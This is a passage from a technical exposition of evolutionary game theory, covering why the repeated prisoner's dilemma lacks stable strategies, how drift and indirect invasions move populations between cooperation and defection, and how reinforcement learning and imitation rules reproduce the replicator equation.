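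Cooperation then spreads for a time before it unravels again. In Lindgren and Verendel's calculations, the cycles continued for some payoffs however rare mutation was, and cycles were possible over a wider range of payoffs in longer games. But as mutation became rarer, Followers took so long to accumulate that the share of time with much cooperation shrank towards zero. In some games, the population could either settle into defection or keep cycling, depending on where it started.

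Cressman's result does not rule this out, because he studied the replicator equation without mutation. Mutation keeps adding Followers and Convincers to a population that seems settled.

A known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough for backward induction, even if the match will almost certainly end sooner. Suppose that each round leads to another with probability 0.9, except that round 100 is always the last. A match has about a 1 in 34,000 chance of reaching round 100. Players with common knowledge of rationality must still defect throughout. But a mutant in a tit-for-tat population that defects only in round 100 gains an average of about 1/17,000 of a point, in a total of about 30. In a population of a few thousand, chance would easily outweigh so small an advantage, so the limit would have practically no effect on selection over any reasonable period.

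### Why indefinite repetition has no ESS

If any round may lead to another, players have no last round to reason backwards from, and tit for tat is an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.9. But it is not an ESS, because tit for tat and unconditional cooperation each score 30 against themselves and against each other, so neither has an advantage.

Like tit for tat, any strategy I that leaves some situation unreached when it plays against itself fails to be an ESS. Suppose a mutant J differs from I only in that situation. If I is tit for tat, for example, J might respond differently to a defection that never happens. I and J then behave identically in every match between them, so all the scores tie, which prevents I from being an ESS.

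The only possible exception is a strategy that randomises so thoroughly that every situation can arise. If this strategy is a Nash equilibrium, cooperating and defecting must be equally good in every situation, or a player could score more by choosing the better one. Constant defection therefore scores the same against the randomising strategy as that strategy scores against itself. But no strategy scores more against a constant defector than another constant defector does, so the randomising strategy can't win the tie-break.

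In 1984 Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein showed that the repeated game has no ESS. A better-known 1987 paper by Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum is narrower in that it covers only pure strategies, which never randomise. They proved that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable when the game is likely enough to continue and several kinds of rare mutant can be present at once.

With that allowance, a rare strategy that only ties with the common one can still gain an advantage from its matches with other rare strategies. Boyd and Lorberbaum's example adds two mutants to a population of tit for tat. Suspicious tit for tat defects first and then copies its opponent, while tit for two tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. When tit for tat meets suspicious tit for tat, the two alternate defections, and tit for tat gets about 23.7 points. Tit for two tats ignores the first defection,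 so both players cooperate from then on, and it gets 27. It scores the same as tit for tat in all other matches, so it spreads as long as mutation keeps supplying suspicious tit for tat.

### Neutral stability allows too much

Neutral stability is a weaker condition, requiring only that no rare alternative can beat the common strategy. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showed in 1995 that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has infinitely many neutrally stable strategies.

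It is easy to construct an infinite family. Choose a number m, and let a strategy defect for the first m rounds and then cooperate for ever, unless either player departs from this plan, in which case it defects for the rest of the match. At a continuation probability of 0.9, no departure pays. Cooperating too early costs a point immediately and cancels the later cooperation, and defecting too late earns 14 from then on instead of 30. Any alternative that ties must follow the same plan, so it also ties when it meets itself. Each value of m therefore gives a neutrally stable strategy, with an expected total of

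10 + 20 × 0.9^m

The total is 30 when m is 0, 28 when m is 1 and about 17 when m is 10. As m grows, the total approaches 10, which is the total for constant defection. Constant defection is also neutrally stable. A biologist using this test can exclude little more than a game theorist using Nash equilibrium.

The economist Stefano Demichelis explains the weakness in *Evolution towards efficient coordination in repeated games, preliminary version* (2012). He points out that a population can punish people who act differently, because others see them do it, but cannot punish people who merely would not join in the punishment. He calls these people silent mutants, and a population can fill up with them while its members go on behaving exactly as before.

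### A path out of every equilibrium

Silent mutants matter because they can change which other mutants succeed. In a tit-for-tat population, unconditional cooperators have no advantage, but in a finite population their share can rise by luck. Let a be that share. At a continuation probability of 0.9, everybody gets 30, while a rare constant defector gets 14 from each tit-for-tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator. Defectors begin to spread when

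14(1 − a) + 50a > 30

which holds when a is more than 4/9. They could not have invaded tit for tat by themselves. Matthijs van Veelen calls this an indirect invasion.

Defectors who begin to spread will not necessarily take over. As they become more common, they give tit for tat an advantage over unconditional cooperation, because tit for tat gets 9 against a defector and unconditional cooperation gets nothing. If unconditional cooperators have drifted up to half the population when a few defectors arrive, the replicator equation for these three strategies predicts that the defectors will peak at under 3 per cent and die out, leaving unconditional cooperators at about 38 per cent.

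The equation has an exact solution. Let r be the number of unconditional cooperators for each tit-for-tat player, let s be the value of r when the first defectors appear, and let D be the defectors' share. Then

D/(1 − D) = [r^(1/9)(16 − 2r) − s^(1/9)(16 − 2s)] / [r^(1/9)(1 + r)]

While defectors are present, r keeps falling. If s is less than 8, the right side reaches zero before r does, so the defectors disappear. If s is more than 8, the right side grows without limit and the defectors take over. Unless chance or further mutants help them, defectors can therefore begin to spread only if unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, and can replace everybody only if that share exceeds 8/9.

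A population of constant defectors can move in the opposite direction. Suspicious tit for tat can drift in, because it also defects for ever against a defector. A newcomer that cooperates twice and then copies its opponent gets 27 against suspicious tit for tat and 8.1 against constant defection. The residents all get 10 from one another, so the newcomer spreads once the suspicious type exceeds about 10 per cent. In this case the constant defectors do die out under the replicator equation, and the population settles at 17/19 newcomers and 2/19 suspicious players, with an average total of about 29.7.

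This path towards cooperation therefore requires much less drift than the path away from it. Other mutants could create shorter paths in either direction, so we cannot infer from the two numbers how much time a population spends cooperating.

García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that if the continuation probability is high enough, every equilibrium has a path out, in which a neutral mutant drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage. The theorem covers the repeated prisoner's dilemma and other repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict. In an earlier version, *In and Out of Equilibrium* (2010), van Veelen and Garcia reported that the paths generally lead both to more cooperation and to less. They expected populations to be somewhat reciprocal and reasonably cooperative on average, even though no equilibrium lasts.

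### Do mutations find the paths?

A path may exist but be too rare for random mutation to find. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tests this by simulating strategies as finite automata. An automaton is a list of internal states, each specifying a move and the state to enter after each possible move by the opponent. Mutations add or remove states, change moves or redirect the links between states, so a sequence of them can turn any automaton into any other. Individuals play in random pairs, and each member of the next generation copies a parent chosen with probability proportional to the parent's score.

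The published runs began with constant defection and used a continuation probability of 0.75, so matches lasted four rounds on average. A lone defector got 4 points rather than 5. Populations of 512 and 1,024 individuals moved back and forth between defection and cooperation.

To find out what caused the changes, García and van Veelen identified the smallest set of strategies that made up 90 per cent of the population. This let them ignore mutants that appeared briefly and vanished. They counted a change as an indirect invasion if neutral mutants entered an equilibrium and a mutant with an advantage followed. In their 2016 work, such invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the changes in populations above 500 and up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000.

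They also wrote an algorithm that calculates the best reply to an automaton, and so determines whether the automaton is a Nash equilibrium. In large populations, nearly all the strategies that became dominant were Nash equilibria. The algorithm cannot check mixtures of strategies, so the measured time in equilibrium may be too low.

This is good evidence that ordinary mutation can find the paths, at least when selection acts on a large population for a long time. Smaller populations deviate more from equilibrium because chance affects them more. García and van Veelen conclude that smarter strategies would not end the cycles, since the theory also covers strategies too complex for any computer to run. They think the level of cooperation depends more on how new strategies arise.

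*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026), however, models a different mutation process, in which mutations help the population reach cooperative equilibria more efficiently and make those equilibria more robust against neutral invasions. A model of a repeated game therefore has to specify how new strategies arise as well as how scores affect existing ones.

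### Mistakes and the price of complexity

A silent mutant remains silent only if play never reaches a situation where it would act differently from the resident strategy. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises from time to time, and a mutant that responds differently will get a different score.

Suppose that one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. They then take turns retaliating, and the victim of the accident expects 26.3 points from the next round onwards. She would get 30 by cooperating unconditionally. Mistakes therefore give an advantage to the unconditional cooperator, previously a silent mutant, and tit for tat is no longer even an equilibrium. Mistakes have the opposite effect when the strategy answers any defection with lasting defection. A mutant that forgives a defection then gets 0 in the next round instead of 1, so selection removes it.

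*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) applies this idea to players who can never be certain to cooperate or to defect. If the minimum chance of making the unintended move is small enough, exactly three of the strategies that depend only on the last round are evolutionarily stable. One nearly always defects. Another, called Grudge, normally cooperates only after both players cooperated. The third, Pavlov, normally cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after different moves.

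Pavlov is an equilibrium only if the temptation to defect is moderate. With the standard payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.9, a player facing Pavlov can defect once, accept one round of mutual defection, and return to cooperation. She gets 5 + 0.9 + 24.3 = 30.2, slightly more than the 30 she would get by always cooperating, so Pavlov is not an equilibrium. If the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, the deviation yields only 29.2, which is less than she would get by always cooperating.

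Mistakes therefore make an ESS possible again, but constant defection can still be one. In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that a pure ESS of the repeated prisoner's dilemma must lead to cooperation if players care about their average score over an endless game, their strategies have finite complexity, and mistakes are extremely rare.

Their argument relies on mutants that can recognise one another. In a population of constant defectors, a mutant can signal by cooperating in the first round, then keep cooperating if its opponent also cooperated and defect otherwise. Against a defector, the mutant loses one point by signalling, which has no effect on an average over endless rounds. It therefore ties with the defectors but does better when it meets another mutant. If the residents punish the signal, the mutant can wait to send it until a mistake has led to the situation where the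 residents' prospects are worst, because they then have no harsher punishment available.

Tit for tat is a mutant of this kind. Its threshold of 1/17 shrinks towards zero as matches get longer, and disappears in Fudenberg and Maskin's infinitely repeated game. The prediction of cooperation depends as much on the players' patience as on their mistakes.

Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson reached a similar result in 1992 by a different method. They studied automata that play an endlessly repeated game and assumed that, when two automata score equally, the one with fewer states wins. Stable automata then maximize the two players' total payoff, which in the standard prisoner's dilemma means cooperation.

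This gives unconditional cooperation an advantage over tit for tat when everybody cooperates, because it needs one state and tit for tat needs two. But a version of Pavlov that starts by defecting uses both its states whenever it meets itself. The two players defect in the first round, treat this as a signal, and cooperate from then on. An unconditional cooperator never gives the signal, so Pavlov keeps defecting and the cooperator gets 0 in every round. No mutant can use fewer states without disrupting this move from defection to cooperation.

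The result changes if each state lowers an automaton's payoff, however slightly, and later rounds count for less than earlier ones. In *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, Schlag (1993) found that the population of only constant defectors is then the only asymptotically stable set that contains a pure strategy. A set is asymptotically stable if a population that starts close enough to it returns to it. In *In and out of Equilibrium II*, Van Veelen and García (2012) likewise found that constant defection is the only ESS with a uniform invasion barrier, a minimum share that every mutant must exceed to invade.

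Constant defection is safe and needs only one state. The only other one-state automaton always cooperates, and it does badly against defectors. Suspicious tit for tat incurs the cost of a second state that it never uses against defectors. If that cost is small enough, however, such mutants are almost neutral and can still drift in, so van Veelen and García expect indirect invasions to remain important. A cost of a thousandth of a point may therefore make constant defection the only ESS without keeping a population at constant defection for long.

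### When the best outcome is already an equilibrium

Demichelis gets closer to a general prediction of efficient play, but for a different kind of game. In his simplest example, two players get 10 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria of a single round, so neither player gains by choosing B when the other chooses A.

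Suppose that two players repeat this game 100 times in a population where everybody always plays B and gets 100. A silent mutant may also play B but switch to A if the other player chooses it. If a second mutant opens with A, it loses the first round and then earns 99 × 10 = 990 against the silent mutant. Against everybody else, it can return to B after two rounds and still get 98. The second mutant averages more than 100 once silent mutants exceed about 0.2 per cent of the population.

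Demichelis deals with drift by requiring whole sets of strategies to be stable. No mutant may do better than a member of the set, and any mutant that does equally well must already belong to it. He proved that the average payoff in such a set approaches the best available as the number of rounds grows. To signal their willingness to change, the players need at most on the order of the square root of the total number of rounds, and one round is enough if their interests are identical.

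He had good reason to leave the prisoner's dilemma to later work. In the game with A and B, silent mutants can let a population move to a better convention, but nobody gains by leaving the best one. In the prisoner's dilemma, silent mutants who fail to retaliate also make defection profitable in a cooperative population.

### What a tie means to a rational player

Drift requires some process that changes the shares of strategies that score equally well, such as births and deaths in a finite population or people copying each other at random. A rational player who is certain to meet tit for tat is indifferent between tit for tat and unconditional cooperation, because she gets 30 from either, but her indifference does not make her switch. The theorems about drift do not apply to her unless she belongs to a population in which such switches accumulate.

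Rational players can face the same problem because of their beliefs. Suppose a player will use one of these two strategies, and her opponent knows this but not which one. If he must choose between tit for tat and constant defection, he should defect when he thinks the probability that she cooperates unconditionally is above 4/9. This is the same threshold as before, now applied to one player's uncertainty about another.

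He can do better by testing her. He defects in round one, then cooperates in round two and sees whether she retaliates. If she does, he keeps cooperating and expects a total of 5 + 0 + 24.3 = 29.3. If she doesn't, he defects from round three onwards and expects 5 + 2.7 + 40.5 = 48.2. Cooperating throughout would give him 30, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that she cooperates unconditionally is more than 1/27 (about 3.7 per cent). A rational opponent can work this out before the first round, whereas in a population the strategy appears only when a mutant plays it.

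Once she considers that he might test her, she is no longer indifferent. Against an opponent who does, tit for tat earns her 28.8 points and unconditional cooperation earns 2.7. If she is unsure only about whether he will test her, she should therefore retaliate, and she would like him to know in advance that she will. If she thinks he is more likely to defect by accident, she has a reason to forgive him, since retaliating would start the long exchange of defections that loses her 3.7 points.

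## Learning and imitation: the same equations without reproduction

A strategy's share can change without births or deaths. The choices of a single player who tends to repeat strategies that have scored well can also follow the replicator equation. Each share x is then the probability that she uses a particular strategy next time, and it changes as she learns.

### One player who repeats what has paid

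In the 1950s Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a mathematical theory of how rewards change behaviour, and in 1973 John Cross applied a simple version of it to economics. A player who follows Cross's rule picks an action at random, according to her current probabilities, and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. If the action had probability p, its probability rises by u(1 − p), and the probability q of each other action falls by uq. A payoff of 1 makes her certain to repeat the action, and a payoff of 0 changes nothing. She doesn't need to know the payoff table, or even that she has an opponent.

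The rule applies to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma once the standard points are divided by 5. In this example, the player and her opponent each cooperate with probability one-half, so the four outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | Her payoff | Change in her probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Only she cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Only she defects | 1 | −0.5 |
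| Both defect | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The average change is −0.075, so she is learning to defect.

The general calculation is short. Let an action have probability p and average payoff f, and let m be the player's average payoff over all her actions. With probability p she chooses this action, and its probability then rises by f(1 − p) on average. When she chooses another action, p falls by p times that action's payoff. The other actions contribute m − pf to her average, so the expected change is

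p × f(1 − p) − p(m − pf) = p(f − m)

This is the right-hand side of the replicator equation. In the example, p is 0.5, f is 0.3 and m is 0.45, which gives −0.075 again.

A real learner jumps about rather than following the expected change exactly. But if we multiply every change by a small learning rate and let her play correspondingly more rounds in each unit of time, her good and bad luck average out. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, proved that the learning model converges to the replicator dynamics in this continuous-time limit. They described the result as a "non-biological interpretation" of evolutionary game theory.

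The limit describes play over a fixed stretch of time, and the end state can be quite different. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the coins match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Under the replicator equation, the players' probabilities circle forever around an even mix. Suppose instead that the players follow Cross's rule with full-sized steps, and both show heads in the first round. The first player gets 1 and shows heads from then on. The second keeps her old probabilities until she happens to show tails, gets 1, and shows tails from then on. The first player now loses every round, but a payoff of 0 never changes her probabilities, so she never tries tails. With smaller steps, the players circle for longer before chance leads each of them to settle on one side of the coin.

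Whether the limit holds also depends on the form of the learning rule. In a working-paper version of the article, Börgers and Sarin gave conditions for it to hold. When those conditions fail, the replicator process still matters, but so does a second effect, which they called probability matching. This effect appears in a learner who reacts to failures as well as successes. Suppose one action succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. After a success, she moves a small fraction of the way towards always choosing the action she just took, and after a failure, she moves the same fraction of the way towards always choosing the other. Her expected change is zero when she chooses the better action 70 per cent of the time, and she then succeeds in 58 per cent of rounds. Under the replicator equation, she would end up always choosing the better action and succeed in 70 per cent.

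A Cross learner's points must make her more likely to repeat the action that earned them, and the rule works the same way whether or not she wants the points. It also avoids the comparison between people that troubled Grüne-Yanoff, because the competition is among one person's actions.

### The same equation in other learning algorithms

Computer scientists use the term reinforcement learning for programs that adjust their behaviour in response to rewards. Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared several such algorithms in games with two actions. Let x be the probability of the first action and g the gap between the average payoffs of the first and the second. Apart from the learning rate, the equations for three of the algorithms are

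Gradient ascent: dx/dt = g

Cross learning: dx/dt = x(1 − x)g

Q-learning: dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g/T − log(x/(1 − x))]

A gradient learner knows how her expected payoff depends on her probabilities and moves them in the direction that raises it fastest. A Q-learner keeps an estimate of each action's value, and T, the temperature, sets how often she experiments. (The equation is for a variant that corrects for how rarely she updates the actions she seldom uses.)

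All three respond to the same payoff gap but weight it differently. If a player cooperates 99 per cent of the time and her opponent half the time, defecting is better by 1.5 points. A gradient learner's cooperation falls at a rate of 1.5, while a Cross learner's falls at only about 0.015, because she rarely defects and so rarely finds out that defecting scores more. A rare mutant spreads slowly for the same reason. A Cross learner also never returns to an action whose probability has reached zero, whereas a gradient learner can.

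The extra term in Q-learning acts rather like mutation because it keeps every action in use. With the standard points and a temperature of 0.5, two Q-learners in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma settle into cooperating about 10 per cent of the time.

The replicator equation also describes a player who learns from remembered payoffs. Suppose she keeps a running total for each action of what it has earned or would have earned, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its total. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is then e raised to the difference between their totals, so the logarithm of the ratio grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of each share grows at the rate f − m. Subtracting one share's rate from another's cancels m and leaves the same payoff difference, so the two processes are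 the same. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, treat this rule as one of a family in which the player maximises her expected total minus a penalty that keeps her from putting everything on one action. Different penalties give different equations.

The whole family shares some of the replicator equation's main properties, which *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) lists for populations. Every stable resting point is a Nash equilibrium. A strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing strategy alone, attracts every path that starts close enough to it. These theorems hold for one person's learning as well as for births and deaths. Hofbauer and Sigmund write that strategies may spread by learning, copying or inheritance, "or even by infection".

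Ido Erev and Alvin Roth proposed a model of how people learn in which a player adds each payoff to a tally for the action that earned it, then chooses each action with probability proportional to its tally. As the tallies grow, each new payoff matters less and learning slows. According to *On the Convergence of Reinforcement Learning*, the long-run behaviour of this rule follows equations related to Maynard Smith's version of the replicator dynamic.

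Biologists get a smooth equation by assuming an infinite population. Barfuss (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, argues that unlimited memory can replace that assumption for a single learner. He tested a Q-learner that collects a batch of experiences before each change in its behaviour. Larger batches kept it closer to the equation's smooth path, but with a batch size of 5,000 it needed 505,000 interactions to make 100 changes. A second version replayed stored experiences and needed only 5,100 interactions. It followed the path well when it was alone in its environment, but not when another learner was present, because it ignored the other's actions. The equation is therefore a good guide to agents that change their behaviour much more slowly than they play, but is less accurate for agents that react to every round.

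### Copying other people

Imitation again involves a population, but no births. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, Schlag (1996; final version 1998) asked what a player should do if she remembers only the last round and can observe one other person's action and payoff. He looked for rules that never lower her expected payoff, whatever the actions turn out to be worth.

Under such a rule, she can only keep her action or copy the one she saw, since any other action might be the worst possible. Under the best such rule, she never copies somebody who did worse, and she copies somebody who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 10 and the other person got 4 more than she did, she copies with probability 0.4.

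The replicator equation follows if everybody uses this rule in a large population and observes others at random. Take two people who observe each other, one using strategy A and the other strategy B. If A's user scored a and B's user scored b, the chance of a switch to A minus the chance of a switch to B is (a − b)/10, whichever of them did better. Because this expression is linear, luck averages out, and the net flow from B to A depends only on the difference between the strategies' average payoffs. Adding up the flows from every other strategy gives an expected change in A's share of

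x(f − m)/10

where x is A's share, f its average payoff and m the population's average payoff. Schlag proved that, over any given number of rounds, a large enough population stays as close as we like to the path that this formula describes. Over a longer time, chance may eliminate a strategy, and imitators can't bring it back.

Copying anybody who did better, by whatever margin, can spread the action with the lower average payoff. Suppose a safe action always yields 2, while a risky one yields 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 4. When a safe player and a risky player compare results, the risky player has done worse 60 per cent of the time. If each always copies the better performer, more people switch to the safe action than away from it, and in a large population everybody ends up with 2. Under proportional imitation, the safe player switches with probability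 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the risky player with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the risky action spreads.

Schlag also describes a rule that gives the same average path but doesn't require seeing anybody else's payoff. A player who scores s gives up her action with probability (10 − s)/10 and copies whoever she happens to see. The safe player switches with probability 0.8 and the risky player with probability 0.6, so the net flow is still 0.2. This partly answers the worry about comparing different people's payoffs, although people with the same score must still be equally likely to give up their action.

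Jonas Björnerstedt and Jörgen Weibull had also derived the replicator equation from imitation. Ania's *Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* describes their model as a continuum of individuals who mimic better performers observed at random. The result depends on how many others each player observes. *Which one should I imitate?* derives a variant of proportional imitation for players who can each observe two others. The population then follows aggregate monotone dynamics, a somewhat wider class of equations.

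Schlag's players want higher payoffs, and they imitate because it is the best way to get them with so little information. Their desire for higher payoffs causes high-scoring strategies to spread, so the modeller doesn't have to assume a separate selection process.

### Rules that lead elsewhere

Players who know the payoff table can do better than copy others, because they can choose the best reply to what others are doing, even if nobody is using it yet. Suppose that players choose between tit for tat and constant defection for a whole match, with the usual continuation probability of 0.9. If they know the share of each strategy in the population, everyone who reconsiders chooses tit for tat when its share is above 1/17 and defection when it is below. The threshold is the same as under the replicator equation, but when one strategy is rare, the population moves much faster towards all tit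 for tat or all defection.

The threshold can even disappear when players have only partial knowledge. A player who looks at five others and chooses the best reply to that sample will play tit for tat if she sees even one person using it, since 1/5 is above the threshold of 1/17. When tit for tat has a tiny share x, almost a fraction 5x of the players who reconsider will see it and adopt it, so it spreads from any starting share. The same is true for every sample size from 2 to 16.

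Players who don't know the payoff table may try every action a few times and keep the one that did best. In *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) studied this procedure in the one-shot game, with a new opponent for every trial. If players try each action once, cooperation dies out. Cooperation does better only when a player meets a cooperator while trying cooperation and a defector while trying defection. If the share of cooperators is x, this happens with probability x(1 − x), which is less than x.

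Two trials of each action are enough to change the result. When nearly everybody defects, two trials of defection usually earn 1 + 1 = 2 points. Two trials of cooperation usually earn nothing, but they earn 3 if one of them meets a cooperator. The chance of this is about twice the share of cooperators in the population, so that share grows. With the standard points and a coin toss to settle ties, it stops growing at about 26 per cent. Arigapudi and colleagues proved that if players try each action at least twice, and the advantage of defecting is small enough for the number of trials, between 28 and 50 per cent of the population cooperates in the stable state. These players want points and learn only from their own results, yet many choose a dominated action because they compare small samples of different opponents. For any given payoffs, defection takes over again if the number of trials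 is large enough.

Imitating the highest earner can lead away from Nash equilibrium even when everyone sees the scores correctly. Fernando Vega-Redondo proved in 1997 that identical firms selling the same product end up at the output where price equals the cost of making one more unit, if they copy whichever firm made the most profit and occasionally make mistakes. Schaffer's two-firm market, where the price is 12 minus total output, shows why. If one firm produces 6 by mistake instead of the equilibrium 4, it earns 12 while the other earns 8. The other copies it, and the price falls to zero. No single mistake leads them back. If one firm cuts its output to 5, it earns 5 and its rival earns 6, so it goes back to producing 6. A firm that compared its profit with its own past profit would have noticed that the first mistake cut it from 16 to 12.

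Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, showed that the theorem fails with the slightest difference in costs. Suppose both firms produce 6, and one has fixed costs 0.02 lower than the other's. If the lower-cost firm cuts its output to 5.9, the price rises to 0.1, and it takes in 0.59 while its rival takes in 0.60. Its lower costs still give it the higher profit, so the rival copies the cut. In small enough steps, the lower-cost firm can lead the other to any common output. In experiments testing this fragility, however, Apesteguia and colleagues found that the original prediction still described market outcomes well.

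The firms go wrong because the one they copy earned its profit partly at their expense. In Schlag's version for two populations, such as buyers and sellers, a seller observes another seller who has dealt with a different buyer, so copying spreads strategies that do well against buyers. A player who copied her own opponent would instead spread strategies that outscore the opponent, as a defector does by getting 14 to tit for tat's 9.

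### Two learners are two populations

A biologist's single population corresponds to a single learner's set of probabilities, so two learners who play each other correspond to two populations. Let x be one learner's probability of playing tit for tat and y the other's, with constant defection as the alternative. If both learn equally fast, and we rescale the totals to suit the rule, they follow

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17y − 1)

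dy/dt = y(1 − y)(17x − 1)

How each learner changes now depends on the other's probability of playing tit for tat, and there is no longer a single threshold. If one learner starts at 1 per cent, the pair learns to cooperate only if the other starts above about 17 per cent. If they start at 15 per cent and 1 per cent, they end up defecting, although a single population starting at the average, 8 per cent, would move to tit for tat.

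(The learners must choose strategies for whole matches. If they instead adjust a single probability of cooperating and take no account of earlier rounds, they are back in the one-shot game and learn to defect, however long the match.)

Mailath's bold and cautious traders, who settle at an even mix in a single population, show a larger difference. Let two separate learners bargain with each other, and let x and y be their probabilities of being bold. Being bold is better for the first by 1 − 2y and for the second by 1 − 2x, which gives

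dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(1 − 2x)

The even mix is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. If x rises slightly above one-half, the second learner becomes more cautious, which makes boldness score better for the first. One learner ends up always bold, scoring 3, and the other always cautious, scoring 1.

In a single population, the mix stayed stable because bold traders met each other, which the E(J, J) term of the ESS test represents. A learner who becomes bolder doesn't play against her own new probabilities, because her opponent has a separate set.

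Selten (1978), in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*, examined contests in which the two sides can tell their roles apart. In such contests every ESS is a strict equilibrium, and lecture notes by Geritz (2011) include a proof. Suppose residents play X in the first role and Y in the second, while a mutant plays X′ in the first role and Y in the second. If X′ does exactly as well against Y as X does, only the tie-break can remove the mutant. But against a mutant, residents and mutants score the same in the first role, because X and X′ tie against Y, and the same in the second role, because both play Y against X′. The resident therefore has no advantage, and the mutant survives. So a strategy can be an ESS only if every alternative does strictly worse against it. This rules out every mixed strategy, because all the actions in an equilibrium mix tie.

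Geritz adds that the nature and size of the difference between the roles don't matter, as long as both players recognise it. In a single population of traders who can see which of them arrived first, "bold if first, cautious if second" is a strict equilibrium and averages 2. The earlier half-and-half mix now fails the test. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* shows that, when the roles themselves don't affect payoffs, the stable outcomes are exactly those that a shared signal could produce by giving strict and symmetric advice. Each player follows the advice and would lose by doing anything else.

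The tie-break in the ESS definition therefore needs players who draw their strategies from a shared pool and can't base their choices on a difference between them, but the players don't have to reproduce. They share a pool if they imitate each other, or if one learning program plays both sides of a bargain with a single set of probabilities. If this program follows the replicator equation in the traders' game, it ends up bold half the time, as the biologist's population does. If two copies of the program learn separately, one can end up bold and the other cautious.

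### Selfish learners with fixed and changing partners

Independent learners can also come to resemble a shared pool if they keep changing partners. Lahkar and Seymour (2013), in *Reinforcement learning in population games*, studied a population of Cross learners, each with her own probabilities. They derived an equation for how the distribution of probabilities changes, with the replicator equation as a special case. If all the learners start with the same probabilities and adjust them in very small steps, their probabilities change together, and each learner meets opponents who have learned what she has.

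In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021) compared fixed and changing partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of their 1,000 simulated learners had a strategy made up of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.9999, so it lasted 10,000 rounds on average. After each match, both players made the small change to their own probabilities that would most improve their score against the partner they had just met. They never copied anybody, and a change could take a learner further from her partner's strategy even if the partner had scored higher.

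With the standard points and random starting strategies, learners in fixed pairs ended with an average only slightly above 1 per round. A few pairs learned to cooperate, and the rest defected. When the same kind of learners changed partners at random after every match, the average first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. Learners who tried small random changes and kept those that helped also did well with changing partners.

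McAvoy and colleagues traced the reversal in a simpler version of the model, where players react only to the partner's last move. At first most learners meet partners who don't reciprocate, so they learn to defect. A few learners still play strategies close to tit for tat after this phase, and anyone who meets one of them can raise her score by cooperating a little more. Once defection is common, the reciprocators also gain by cooperating more readily and forgiving some defections. Because partners keep changing, a few reciprocators can affect many defectors, whereas in a fixed pair a defector whose partner doesn't reciprocate never meets anyone who does.

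McAvoy and colleagues studied players who try only to score points, and obtained a sequence of strategies similar to the one Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund had found in a population where successful strategies replicate. In Nowak and Sigmund's population, random strategies gave way to constant defection, then to tit for tat, and finally to a more forgiving version of it.

Changing partners also helped in a version of the game where players do best by taking turns defecting. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the cooperator gets −1, so players who alternate average 4 per round. Fixed pairs mostly ended up defecting. With changing partners, learners in larger groups came to cooperate, and those in still larger groups came to alternate. The simulations showed no simple threshold for group size.

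In the battle of the sexes, learners do better with fixed partners than with changing ones. Each of two players either insists on her own preference or gives way. If only one insists, she gets 3 and the other gets 2. They get 1 each if both insist and nothing if both give way. Fixed pairs quickly came close to the best average, 2.5, with one partner always insisting and the other always giving way, much like the bold and cautious traders. With changing partners, learners who have become used to insisting will keep meeting each other, and the population had trouble reaching or keeping a high average.

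The outcome also depends on the starting strategies. Two learners who start with tit for tat keep cooperating, while two who start with unconditional cooperation learn to exploit each other and end in mutual defection. If everybody starts with constant defection, changing partners doesn't help, because no small change in strategy would raise anyone's score. In a finite population of births and deaths, suspicious tit for tat could still drift in and make cooperation possible. But learners who change only when they can gain don't drift, so they keep defecting.

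## The evolution of preferences and learning rules

A learner who changes her behaviour only when she can raise her score may keep defecting forever, and she might score more if she wanted something besides points. To study this possibility, economists and biologists use two-layer models. Players choose or learn according to their preferences, while a separate material payoff, such as money or offspring, determines which preferences become more common.

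Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992, though Güth named it later. In this approach, as *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) describes it, preferences shape behaviour, behaviour determines fitness, and fitness governs how preferences evolve. According to Heller and Mohlin's *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019), economists have used the approach to explain altruism, spite and reciprocity.

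### Earning more profit by wanting something else

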